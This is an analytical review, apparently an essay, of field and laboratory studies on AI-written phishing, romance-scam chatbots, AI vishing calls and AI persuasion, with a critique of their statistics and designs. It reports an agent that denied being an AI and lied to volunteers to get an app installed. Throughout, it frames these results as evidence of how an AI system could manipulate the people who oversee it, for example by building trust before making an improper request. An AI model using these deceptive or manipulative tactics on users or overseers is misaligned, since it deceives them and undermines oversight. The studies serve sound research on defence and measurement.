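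The study also allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers randomly chose 600 people with profiles to receive generic emails instead of personalised ones. Half were sent the generic email written by the AI and half the one written by the human. Personalised AI emails got 1.5 times as many clicks per delivered email as the generic AI email (95% interval 0.96 to 2.4) and 2.1 times as many as the generic human email (1.2 to 3.5). Combining the two generic groups gives a ratio of 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5).

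The 1.5 is the best estimate of what personalisation adds when an AI writes both emails, but its interval just includes no gain. The combined figure makes it fairly likely that personalisation helped. Czybik and colleagues report highly significant differences between AI spear phishing and both generic emails (p < 0.00001), but that calculation includes all the people without profiles.

Even the fairer comparison doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of the choice of lure. The personalised emails covered many topics, while everyone in a generic group got the same email. At San Diego, click rates for generic lures ranged from 2% to 31%, so the result depends heavily on which generic email the researchers used. The password reset was probably a weak choice, because staff had seen similar emails in training.

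Two earlier campaigns at Braunschweig support this suspicion. In 2024, 5.3% of the academic staff who received a generic password email clicked (192 of 3,652), as did 7.0% of the other staff who received another (182 of 2,607). The click rate for the personalised AI emails was about 1.5 times that of the second campaign. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff have since become better at spotting such emails, but also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible reasons for the lower rates.

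BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger than the study found, because the models were simple and the staff knew about the exercise and had all done security training. Better models might well widen the gap between personalised and generic emails, but staff without warning or training would probably click on more generic emails too. The training may even have exaggerated the benefit of personalisation, since it gave staff practice at recognising password resets but perhaps little with invitations tailored to their work.

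### A human writer did much better

The senior researcher's emails got clicks from 24 of the 99 recipients, or 24.2% (95% interval 17% to 34%). That is 2.3 times the rate for AI spear phishing, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is also fair in that the researchers picked the 100 targets at random from everyone with a public profile.

The human writer had only seven minutes per person, five to read web pages and two to write. The sender had to come from the same list the AI used, so the topics were similar. Heiding's study lacked this test, since its experts wrote one email for a whole group. But the Braunschweig result comes from one writer, who may have been unusually good, and from much weaker models than attackers can now use.

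Among people with a profile, the researcher's individual emails got about five times as many clicks as the generic human email. The lures differed in this comparison too, but the gap is far bigger than the one between personalised and generic AI emails. The small models therefore seem to have achieved only part of what personalisation might achieve.

Czybik and colleagues call the human emails an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but it is unclear why. An expert with an hour per target might do better than one with seven minutes, and there is no obvious reason why a model could not do better than either.

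The AI's advantages were speed and price. Each email took it about 45 seconds and cost three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the researcher needed 29 minutes of work per click. The AI is clearly the better choice for reaching thousands of employees, but the 24% matters more for an attack on one particular overseer.

Czybik and colleagues counted only clicks and did not ask anyone for a password. They invited people who clicked to fill in a survey, but only 19 of 498 did, too few to tell whether the others had believed the email or were just curious.

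### People with the longest profiles clicked least

To test whether having more information about someone makes it easier to write them a convincing email, the researchers divided the people with public profiles into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile the AI had written. Clicks on personalised emails were about half as common in the group with the longest profiles as in the other two. The last column below combines the AI-written and human-written generic emails, and all rates are shares of delivered emails.

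| Length of profile | AI spear phishing | Generic phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made almost no difference. For those with short profiles, it more than doubled the click rate.

Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. When the models had only a few facts about someone, they repeated them in short, focused emails, but with many facts they paraphrased and drifted off topic, so the emails felt less personal.

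The evidence for this comes from three text comparisons. The researchers first measured how closely the wording of each profile matched the web text behind it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 60th-percentile score was 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. They then measured how much of each profile reappeared in the email. The median was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones. Finally, they compared the most common words in each profile with those in the email. The overlap was very low for 65% of people with short profiles, 62% with medium ones and 70% with long ones.

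These differences don't explain the click rates very well. The first measure fell a lot between short and medium profiles, yet those two groups clicked about equally often. The other two measures hardly varied. Also, 17% of a long profile is usually more text than 18% of a short one, so the emails to people with long profiles may have contained more personal detail.

Another possibility is that people with long profiles are more careful with all email, perhaps because they are senior academics who get a lot of it and have learned to ignore most of it. But then they should also have clicked less on the generic emails, and they clicked about as often as everyone else. This evidence is weak because it rests on ten clicks, too few to rule out that people with long profiles are half as likely to click on anything.

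Another possible explanation is that some of the lures resembled emails these people often receive. Established researchers get many unwanted invitations to conferences and offers to collaborate, so they could be quick to delete such emails while being no more suspicious than their colleagues of a staff survey or a password reset. This would fit both columns of the table, but Czybik and colleagues did not collect data on jobs or seniority that could confirm it.

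The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving the models a shortened profile for half of the people with long ones. If the models were the problem, the shorter profiles would have led to more clicks. The answer matters for AI overseers, many of whom have published papers and long public profiles. Natural wariness of these lures would give them some protection, but if the small models merely used the information poorly, a better model would remove that protection.

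### Other tests of personal detail

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, avoided part of this difficulty by controlling how much detail each email contained. They showed working adults AI-written phishing emails and asked what they would do with them. The simplest emails used only the person's workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project.

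Across 1,436 responses, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% with each level, which would roughly double the odds from the first level to the fourth. Extra detail also made the people who would not click less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would delete it.

The survey measured only stated intentions, from people who knew the emails were simulated. Still, it suggests that personal detail does not generally put people off, at least when the researchers choose it carefully. This makes it more likely that the drop at Braunschweig came from the kind of people who have long profiles, or from how the models used the material, than from the detail itself.

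A workplace trial in the Netherlands had more mixed results. Brachten (2025), a master's student at Utrecht University, sent AI-personalised phishing emails to staff at a professional services firm. According to the project's website, Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email*, the firm was KPMG and the emails were personalised using job title, department and office location. People clicked on the personalised emails significantly more often than on generic ones and were more likely to complete the requested action.

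Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the action than emails tailored to the individual. Brachten suggests that very personal emails may make some people suspicious. The trial found no significant difference between GPT-4o and its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-4o mini.

The comparison between the two kinds of personalisation is probably more reliable than the comparison with generic emails. The website describes a randomised trial whose control group would get generic emails, but the thesis compares the personalised emails with past generic ones. Those earlier emails may have used weaker lures or reached staff at a busier time.

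In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) also found that AI-personalised emails did substantially better than a generic one. Here too, the groups differed. The personalised emails went to students on cybersecurity and machine learning courses who had filled in a form and consented to the use of their data. The generic email went to engineering students on a list supplied by the university's IT department. Students who sign up for a study may pay more attention to their email, but cybersecurity students may be harder to fool, so it isn't clear which kind of email the difference favoured.

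Maroni also found that a message needed the recipient's correct name to be credible, and that a relevant topic made people much more likely to click. Errors may therefore have been another problem with the long profiles at Braunschweig, where the models sometimes mixed up people with similar names. A longer profile has more room for mistakes, and one obvious mistake could outweigh several correct facts.

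### AI-written phishing without a profile

Earlier field studies tested whether AI could write a good phishing email without researching each recipient. The most detailed, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), covered 9,129 employees of a large American public university, including student workers. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions.

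All six emails appeared to come from inside the university and bypassed its spam filters. One, seemingly from the recipient's supervisor, asked staff to enter information about their professional development. Another invited people to reserve glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, for which the university was planning events. A third was a job offer from an employee the recipient didn't know. Each employee got one email, and the percentages are shares of recipients.

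| Lure | Clicked, human email | Clicked, AI email | Entered data, human email | Entered data, AI email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | 4.8% | 5.4% |

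The AI did clearly better than the human with the eclipse email and about as well with the other two, which had combined click rates of 13.1% for the human and 13.0% for the AI. Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The researchers made small changes to the professional's emails so that they matched the AI's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. The test therefore mainly compared wording. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes any advantage the professional might have gained by choosing a better approach.

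The choice of lure mattered much more than the choice of writer. About 21.5% of recipients clicked on the link in the supervisor's request, more than four times the rate for the job offer. This may be partly because the request used a real working relationship, which an attacker could find in the university's public directory. As at Indiana, where students trusted emails that seemed to come from friends, knowing one of the target's relationships may help an attacker more than a long profile. The topics also differed, so the sender may not explain the whole difference.

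Technical staff did no better than the university as a whole. Of the 201 people in IT and information security, 27 (13.4%) clicked and 10 (5.0%) entered data, compared with 11.5% and 5.1% overall.

Czybik and colleagues summarise two larger studies that also found AI could write effective generic phishing. Marie Weinz and colleagues tested 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, though some may not have received an AI-written email because the study also tested phishing with QR codes. Click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and AI-written emails sometimes beat conventional ones. Nathan Sniegowski's 2025 master's thesis at Marquette University, which covered 23,743 people, found that emails from specially trained models often seemed more credible because they were polished and suited their context.

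These studies are large enough to show that AI-written phishing works on ordinary employees. They are weaker evidence of how it compares with the best human-written phishing, because each tested only a few fixed emails. At Braunschweig, there was no clear difference in performance between the AI's generic emails and the human's.

At the American university, Bethany and colleagues also surveyed the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 answered. They rated the internal email address as the strongest reason for trusting the message, with an average score of 4.8 out of 5, while urgency scored 3.4. Some said they had talked to their supervisor about professional development earlier that day. Everyone in the group had received the same email, but to them it must have looked like a follow-up to that conversation.

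## Chatbots that build trust before they ask

The sender of a phishing email gets one attempt and can't explain away anything that looks odd. An AI system that worked with an overseer every day could answer their questions and be useful for weeks before asking for something it shouldn't have.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, came closest to testing this. For a week, volunteers exchanged messages with a person and an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% installed the AI's app, and 18% installed the human's. The difference is about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps.

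### A week on WhatsApp

The experiment imitates the middle stage of a romance scam, in which a criminal builds a friendship with someone online over weeks or months before steering them into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and chatted to them, and senior staff took over to carry out the theft. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI could do the chatting.

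Thirty-two people from one university's community and networks enrolled, and 22 finished. They had agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online, to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and to let the researchers log the messages. They knew that the researchers were withholding some details, but not that one partner was an AI or that anyone would ask them for a favour. The researchers explained everything at the end and offered to delete the participants' data.

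Both partners followed a daily plan based on scammers' manuals, though the conversations had to stay platonic. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It waited a few minutes before replying, restarted lapsed conversations and, on the researchers' instructions, denied being an AI.

The human partners came from the same university, chatted as part of their regular work and had six hours of training. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, which seems to overstate their experience. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) goes further, citing the result as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators. Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers, with months of practice, would do better than the study's human partners.

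### What the trust ratings measured

On a scale from 1 to 5, the volunteers' trust in the AI averaged 3.78 and their trust in the human 3.31, according to Greenberg. Even with 22 people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), because each person rated both partners.

But the overall score combines several kinds of trust. The AI clearly did better on emotional trust, such as whether people felt they could confide in their partner, and on connection, which included whether the chats made them less lonely. Its lead was less certain on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076). Reliability probably matters most to an overseer reading an AI system's account of its own work.

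The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Some of its advantage may have come from persistence, which a real AI attacker could also use. The AI in the study tried to revive conversations that had gone quiet and answered late at night if a volunteer wrote first.

A larger study supports the finding about emotional trust. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students took part in a 15-minute text exchange designed to make strangers feel close. When the questions were personal and students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to characters written by an AI than to real people. This seems to have been because the AI's answers disclosed more about the supposed writer.

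The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, so the partners did not adapt to anything the students wrote. People may come to feel close to a chatbot in less than a week and without a real conversation. But students felt less close when the researchers said that the partner was an AI, and people who oversee an AI normally know that it is one. Nobody asked the students for a favour, so the study can't show whether closeness makes people comply.

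### Ten people against four

Gressel and colleagues report compliance rates but not the number of people who complied. With 22 volunteers, the rates are consistent with 10 people installing the AI's app and 4 installing the human's. Those counts would give 95% confidence intervals of 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

They call the difference significant but report no test. Since everyone received both requests, a test would depend on the people who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, six people agreed only to the AI's, and p is about 0.03. If one of the four agreed only to the human's, p rises to 0.07.

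Leaving out the ten people who withdrew also makes the rates look higher. They left because they lacked time or interest, and people who don't enjoy chatting to a stranger probably won't install an app at that stranger's request. Counting them as refusals lowers the rates to 31% and 13%.

A bigger problem is that the two partners promoted different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game. On the fifth day, the AI said it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and two days later it asked the volunteer to try the app and review it. Helping a friend with a project is a better reason to install something than a game recommendation. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made people suspicious. That concern is reasonable, but they could have had the AI recommend the game to half of the volunteers and the human recommend it to the other half. Because they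 didn't, the study can't separate the effect of the partner from that of the request, and the San Diego tests showed how much a lure alone can matter.

The experiment also doesn't show that a week of chatting made people more compliant, because nobody received the request on the first day. The researchers don't report whether people who trusted the AI more were more likely to install its app.

### Deception or a favour?

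Installing the app was reasonable, since it was a safe program from an official app store and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. The AI also mentioned that the study was ending, so some volunteers may have assumed that the app was part of it. But the study's rules barred volunteers from sending or requesting links, and the AI sent one, so some of those who refused may simply have been following the rules.

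The AI lied about what it was and about having worked on the app, but the volunteers knew roughly what they were agreeing to. Ordinary friendliness could explain most of the 46%. The figure is still relevant because romance scammers exploit friendliness, but the result counts as manipulation only if people would have refused had they known the truth. The exit survey asked whether knowing that the partner was an AI would have changed their responses, but the paper doesn't include the answers. Gressel and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the compliance rate as a prediction of how many people would lose money.

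Only one volunteer realized without being told that they were talking to an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, which can make people overconfident. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the messages must have contained real clues. A one-sentence warning at the start might have changed the results a great deal.

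The volunteers had little to lose beyond a few minutes and some space on their phones. For a week, the agent could reply to anything they wrote, which is far more freedom than an email gives an attacker, but the researchers planned its topics and let it make only one request. Installing an app is a more deliberate act than clicking a link. The 46% is an average for one agent, and the researchers did not test other approaches to see which worked best.

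Newer models may be less likely to take on this role. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model in the experiment is no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this test probably includes the request for money, whereas the friendly stage before it gives a safeguard little to detect. In their own recent check, Claude Opus 5 never admitted to being an AI when simply asked, though it did when told the deception was unethical.

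### Phone calls to a pretend secretary

In an earlier experiment with AI voice calls, it was easier to tell when someone had made a mistake. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls from an AI system built on GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing that the callers were AI. One of the three callers tried to obtain a fictitious password, social security number or direct phone number for the chief executive.

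In total, 124 people (52%) gave up the information. The researchers ran the experiment four times with new participants, each time with a stronger warning.

| Instructions to the participants | Gave up the information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
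| The company has suffered phone attacks, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The 77% figure is weak evidence of deception, since a helpful secretary with no instructions might well pass on a phone number. The 33% figure is stronger evidence because those people knew about the attacks and still gave the information away. However, they were protecting invented secrets in a paid role-play and might have taken more care with real ones.

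Recognising the AI didn't reliably protect people. Afterwards, 82% said they had realised immediately or after a few exchanges that the caller was an AI. Even if everyone who hadn't realised gave up the information, at least 81 of the 124 people who gave it up must have recognised the AI. Hindsight may have inflated the 82%, and synthetic voices have probably become harder to recognise since. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners correctly classified recordings of scam calls as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

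Conversation helps the target as well as the attacker. When one participant asked the caller for the chief executive's name, the system invented one, and the participant hung up. Gressel's agent made similar slips, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, but recovered by apologising. Failed calls lasted about 127 seconds on average, and successful ones 92. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer calls give people more time to notice something wrong. Successful calls may also be shorter because they end once the caller gets the information it asked for.

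A direct request also shows how people resist, which an unclicked link does not. Of the 116 people who didn't give up the information, 48 offered to transfer the call or asked the caller to email the company rather than refusing outright. An overseer who is unsure about a request can similarly ask a colleague.

### Does a good record make a later lie more effective?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly varied how often a model was right, which the romance-scam study did not. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered difficult questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how far the students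 would follow the model after that.

After four correct answers, a false argument moved students' confidence about 46 points towards the wrong answer, compared with about 23 points after a mixed record. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, and they had been unsure about the last question. With true and false arguments combined, the better record significantly affected confidence (p = 0.026), but its effect on whether students changed their answer was less certain (p = 0.086).

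Those students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When Jones and colleagues withheld this feedback in later tests, the model's record made no clear difference to how often it persuaded people. A model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Trust mostly started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. An AI system may therefore win an overseer's trust without weeks of good behaviour, particularly if the overseer rarely finds out which answers were wrong.

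### Field tests on scammers

Outside the laboratory, researchers have tried long deceptive conversations on scammers, who had not consented to take part. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system that used ChatGPT to pose as a victim in emails to 2,638 scam addresses, with a person checking each message before it went out. It got replies from 1,285 of them, and those exchanges lasted 11 days on average. Siadati and colleagues report that scammers disclosed financial details, such as bank accounts, at a rate of about 32%. *Anansi* (2026) describes a similar system for responding to fake job offers, which used text messages, WhatsApp and Telegram and called in a person when the model's replies looked artificial.

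These targets had real money at stake and did not know they were being tested. But scammers give account details to anyone who seems ready to pay, so the disclosure is a normal part of their job, and their only mistake is believing that the victim exists. As a measure of manipulability, the disclosure has much the same weakness as the app.

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) covers far more conversations (18,648) but uses a model as the victim. Employers could run multi-message tests on their own staff, as they already run email tests, but even simulated phone calls seem to be rare. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, an announcement from a company that supplied some of the data, quotes the team behind Verizon's annual data breach report as saying they "struggled to find companies" running such calls.

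## Why the results differ, and how they compare with games

Success rates in the tests so far range from 2% to 77%. The table compares the main results, with the weakest comparable condition in each study as its baseline. The San Diego and Braunschweig rates are shares of delivered emails, those from Heiding and colleagues are shares of emails sent, the quiz rates are shares of answers, and the rest are shares of people.

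| Subjects | What they knew | Who wrote the messages | What counted as success | Baseline rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana students | Nothing | Researchers | Entering a valid password | 16%, email from a stranger | 72%, email under a friend's name |
| San Diego hospital staff | Their employer ran tests | A security company | Click | 2%, Outlook password | 31%, vacation policy |
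| University volunteers (Heiding and colleagues) | Marketing emails would come | AI or researchers | Click | 12%, adapted spam | 56%, AI with human corrections |
| Braunschweig staff with a public profile | A phishing exercise was coming | AI or a researcher | Click | 6%, generic emails | 24%, researcher's individual emails |
| WhatsApp volunteers | It was a study of online relationships | AI or university staff | Installing an app | 18%, human partner | 46%, AI partner |
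| People paid to play a secretary | They were playing a part | AI | Giving up invented secrets | 33%, strongest warning | 77%, no warning |
| Quiz takers | Advice might be unhelpful | AI or paid persuaders | Choosing the wrong answer | 30%, no adviser | 46%, deceptive AI |
| Google DeepMind's finance volunteers | They were trying out an investment platform | AI | Switching sides on an investment | 35%, cards | 65%, manipulative AI |
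| AI-box gatekeepers | Everything except the arguments | A human player | Releasing the "AI" | None | Unknown |

These figures can't show whether people are easier to manipulate in one kind of test than another, because success means something different in almost every row. The phone calls have the highest rate, but those participants gave away invented secrets, while the Indiana students gave away real passwords. Comparisons within a row are more informative. In six of the eight studies with rates, a different message, sender or warning at least doubled the success rate.

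### Why 54% in one study and 10% in another?

AI-written spear phishing got clicks from 54% of recipients in the test by Heiding and colleagues and from about 10% at Braunschweig. The first group was small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The choice of denominator explains almost none of the difference either, because the Braunschweig rate is about 10% whether the emails are counted as sent or delivered. Unread emails could matter more, since some university staff may rarely open their work account. But 24% of similar staff clicked in the researcher's individual emails, so at least about that share were reading their email. Even if only 24% were, the AI's click rate among readers would have been about 43%, still below the 54%, which also counts people who may never have opened the email.

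The strength of the models probably explains much of the difference. The Braunschweig study used small models, and a human writer choosing from the same list of senders got 2.3 times as many clicks as they did. Heiding's team used much stronger models, which did about as well as human experts. If a stronger model had matched the human writer at Braunschweig, the click rate would have been 24% instead of 10%.

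The baseline lure changes how impressive the 54% and the 10% look, but not the figures themselves. Heiding and colleagues describe their AI emails as 350% better than the control email. If the control had done as well as San Diego's vacation email, the same 54% would have been only 75% better.

The results may also differ because of who the readers were and what they expected. The volunteers had responded to flyers and mailing lists, and people who sign up with strangers for a $5 gift card may be more willing to answer a stranger's email. They also expected marketing emails, so an unfamiliar sender was less surprising. But expecting emails isn't enough to make people click. Only 12% of the control group clicked, although they expected emails too, and the older Californians who had agreed to a study on emails clicked on 4.5% of the emails sent to them.

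The generic emails give a rough idea of how much all this mattered. They drew clicks from 12% of the volunteers and 6% of the Braunschweig staff with public profiles, a factor of two. Multiplying that by the factor of 2.3 for better writing gives 4.6, which is close to the whole gap. This calculation is fragile because the 12% is three people and the two groups received different generic emails. Still, it suggests that an employer whose staff have just had a warning should expect a click rate well below 54%, even when a good model writes the emails.

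### What a warning changes

Part of that factor of two may come from the notice that Braunschweig sent its staff a week before the test. The best evidence on how much difference a warning can make comes from *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019), which describes an experiment on 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs who didn't know they were taking part.

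In December 2015 all the staff received a fake email about a full mailbox, apparently from the IT department. A quarter of them had already received three emails with infographics about phishing, the last one 12 days earlier. Another quarter had received a different fake email 40 days earlier, followed the same day by a message explaining that it was fake. Another group had received both, and the control group neither. Nobody was told that another test was coming, so these warnings were more general than Braunschweig's.

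About a third of the control group clicked, and the rate was 7 to 9 percentage points lower in the other groups. In the control group, 22% entered a password, compared with 16% of those who got infographics, 14% of those who got the earlier fake email and 13% of those who got both. The earlier fake email also made people more careful after clicking. Among those who reached the fake site, 68% of the control group entered a password, compared with 58% of those who had seen a fake email before. Baillon and colleagues didn't store the passwords, so they can't say how many were real.

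These estimates may be slightly too low. After the first fake email, one division of the ministry posted a notice about it online, which also warned people in the control group. When the researchers left that division out, the estimated reductions in clicking grew to between 8 and 12 points.

Baillon and colleagues can't rule out that the earlier fake email made staff more careful by leading them to think their employer could see who gave away a password. Staff at San Diego already knew that their employer ran tests. If that knowledge alone makes people careful, semi-consented workplace tests understate, perhaps by as much as a third, how easily people without it would fall for the same email.

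The ministry's results also show that a change of lure can easily hide the effect of a warning. In the groups that got two fake emails, about 15% clicked on the first and more than 20% on the second. Without a control group, the ministry might have concluded that experience made people more likely to click. The second email was probably harder to spot, but people also had less time to click on the first because its debriefing came sooner.

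If the warning at Braunschweig reduced clicks by about a quarter, as at the ministry, staff would have clicked 14% of the time without it instead of 10%. Warnings had a larger effect in the phone experiment, where they cut the success rate from 77% to 33%. With an effect that large, the Braunschweig rate without a warning would have been 24%. Both estimates are far below 54%, so the warning was probably only one of several causes of the difference.

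Age differences should, if anything, have narrowed the gap. Ministry staff over 45 were almost 15 percentage points more likely to click than those aged 16 to 25, and people recruited through flyers at universities are probably younger than university staff as a whole.

Laboratory studies have more directly varied what people know about the test. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people role-played managing 50 emails, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about spotting phishing. The informed half took longer over their decisions and handled the phishing emails better. They did so by telling phishing from genuine email more accurately, not by calling more emails phishing.

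That result makes it hard to correct for awareness. Informed people who read more carefully are doing the task differently, so their results show little about how they would do it without the hint. If they only became more suspicious of every email, researchers could estimate the shift from how many genuine emails they rejected.

*The design of phishing studies* (2015), which also had 117 participants and seems to describe the same experiment, therefore warns that studies asking people to identify phishing may not represent real users. It adds that performance varied greatly with the type of sender, so a study with only a few emails can also mislead. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?*, an earlier role-play study in a computer laboratory, also found that informed participants handled phishing better.

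All these comparisons probably understate the effect of awareness, because even the uninformed participants knew they were sorting emails for a researcher. It is less clear that a reminder protects people for long. *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), an Australian government report, says other researchers have questioned how far priming or training prevents people from becoming victims. Expertise didn't reliably help in the laboratory either. In *Phishing for the Truth*, people with formal training in information systems did worse overall, and technical staff also did poorly in several workplace tests.

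### Asking people whether they would click

Some researchers avoid deception by showing people phishing messages and asking what they would do. *Engineered Persuasion*, by Francia and colleagues, surveyed 180 American workers who knew that every email was a simulated attack written by an AI. They still chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses. The share was 31.9% for emails that mentioned only the person's workplace and 43.0% for those that also named a coworker and a shared project. The most personal emails scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personal ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

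The 36.9% is more than three times the click rate for AI spear phishing at Braunschweig, whose staff didn't know which emails were fake. One likely reason is that everyone in a survey reads the message. Many people with a full inbox delete an email based on its subject line or never get to it, and the survey didn't offer ignoring it as an answer. The question was also strange, because participants had to imagine not knowing what the researchers had just told them. Francia and colleagues therefore use the survey to compare levels of personal detail and say that it can't estimate real click rates.

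Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier study of text messages at the same university, Brigham Young. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, they gave each of 25 people 12 printed messages written for that person, half by GPT-4 and half by students. Participants ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of the AI's messages and 21% of the students', a difference of ten messages out of 300 that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The topic made more difference than the writer. Participants said they would click on 38% of messages about their jobs, compared with 19% for hobbies and 17% for things they had posted on social media.

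The links may have put the students at a disadvantage. Most students left a placeholder for the link, which the researchers replaced with a shortened web address. GPT-4 almost always made up its own link. Ten of the 25 participants said shortened links made them suspicious, so the AI's small lead may have had little to do with its writing.

The researchers trust their comparisons between messages more than the percentages themselves. Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) omits this caution in its report on the study. It states that AI messages "fooled people 28% of the time", although nobody in the study received a text message or clicked on anything.

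In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) asked 70 people how suspicious they found various emails, on a scale from 1 to 5, but not whether they would click. Half of the participants saw AI-written phishing emails based on Instagram posts and gave them an average rating of 2.75. The other half saw real phishing emails and gave them an average of 4.44. The first group rated legitimate emails 3.11, so the AI-written phishing seemed slightly less suspicious to them.

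This is decent evidence that AI-written phishing reads better than much of what criminals send. It is weaker evidence about spear phishing, because the posts belonged to other people, so the raters couldn't tell whether the details were correct. The genuine emails came from the archives of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old office email may well look odd without context.

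*The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) checked how well such answers predict behaviour. Ninety-seven students rated how suspicious they found 84 fake emails that an earlier field experiment had sent to unsuspecting people. Emails that looked less suspicious in the laboratory had drawn more clicks in the field, but the correlation was weak (−0.22, p = 0.048). The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since each email had gone to only about 40 people and nearly half of the emails had drawn no clicks.

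The students also rated an email as safer if the one before it had been more suspicious. A laboratory score therefore depends partly on which other emails the experimenter included.

Hakim and colleagues couldn't test whether the most trusting raters were also the most likely to click, because different people took part in the field and the laboratory. In *Using phishing experiments and scenario-based surveys to understand security behaviours in practice*, Rocha Flores, Holm and colleagues (2014) compared survey answers with behaviour in phishing experiments at three organisations and found no correlation. Trust and attitudes to risk were linked to what people did, while helpfulness and computer experience were linked to what they said they would do. Participants may have understood the survey scenarios differently, which would weaken any correlation. Still, an employer who used a questionnaire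 to identify the staff most at risk would probably pick many of the wrong people.

People's survey answers about whether they would click could differ from what they do for several reasons. Someone answering a survey is thinking about the message, whereas someone clicking at work may be thinking about the next meeting. People may also be embarrassed to admit that they would fall for the message, or may not know whether they would. These errors don't all shift the stated rate in the same direction, so researchers can't convert it to a click rate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

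### Are phishing tests better than games?

Phishing tests have a clear advantage over games because their targets don't know they are being tested. People who expect a fake get better at spotting it, so a game tests them when they are close to their most careful. Even with a cover story, the WhatsApp volunteers knew that researchers were logging every message, while an employee clearing an inbox has no reason to think about that.

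Phishing tests also have the advantage of measuring people's real habits. Many staff at San Diego lapsed once in eight months, and a two-hour game cannot record a lapse that infrequent. Hakim and colleagues, who built a laboratory test themselves, call phishing people at home or at work "perhaps the gold standard" for measuring susceptibility.

In the real setting, coincidences occur that no experimenter would script, such as a fake request arriving just after a real conversation on the same subject. People there can also protect themselves in ways the quiz takers couldn't, such as by asking a colleague.

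Games are much better at testing dialogue, which the workplace email tests left out. They also measure beliefs, as the quiz did with its confidence ratings. A click doesn't show whether the person believed the email, and asking afterwards rarely works because so few people answer.

Employers can also assign staff at random, as San Diego and the Dutch ministry did, so clean controls give games less of an advantage than they seem to. But staff talk to each other, so Baillon and colleagues assigned whole units of the ministry to each group. The online notice still reached people who weren't supposed to know.

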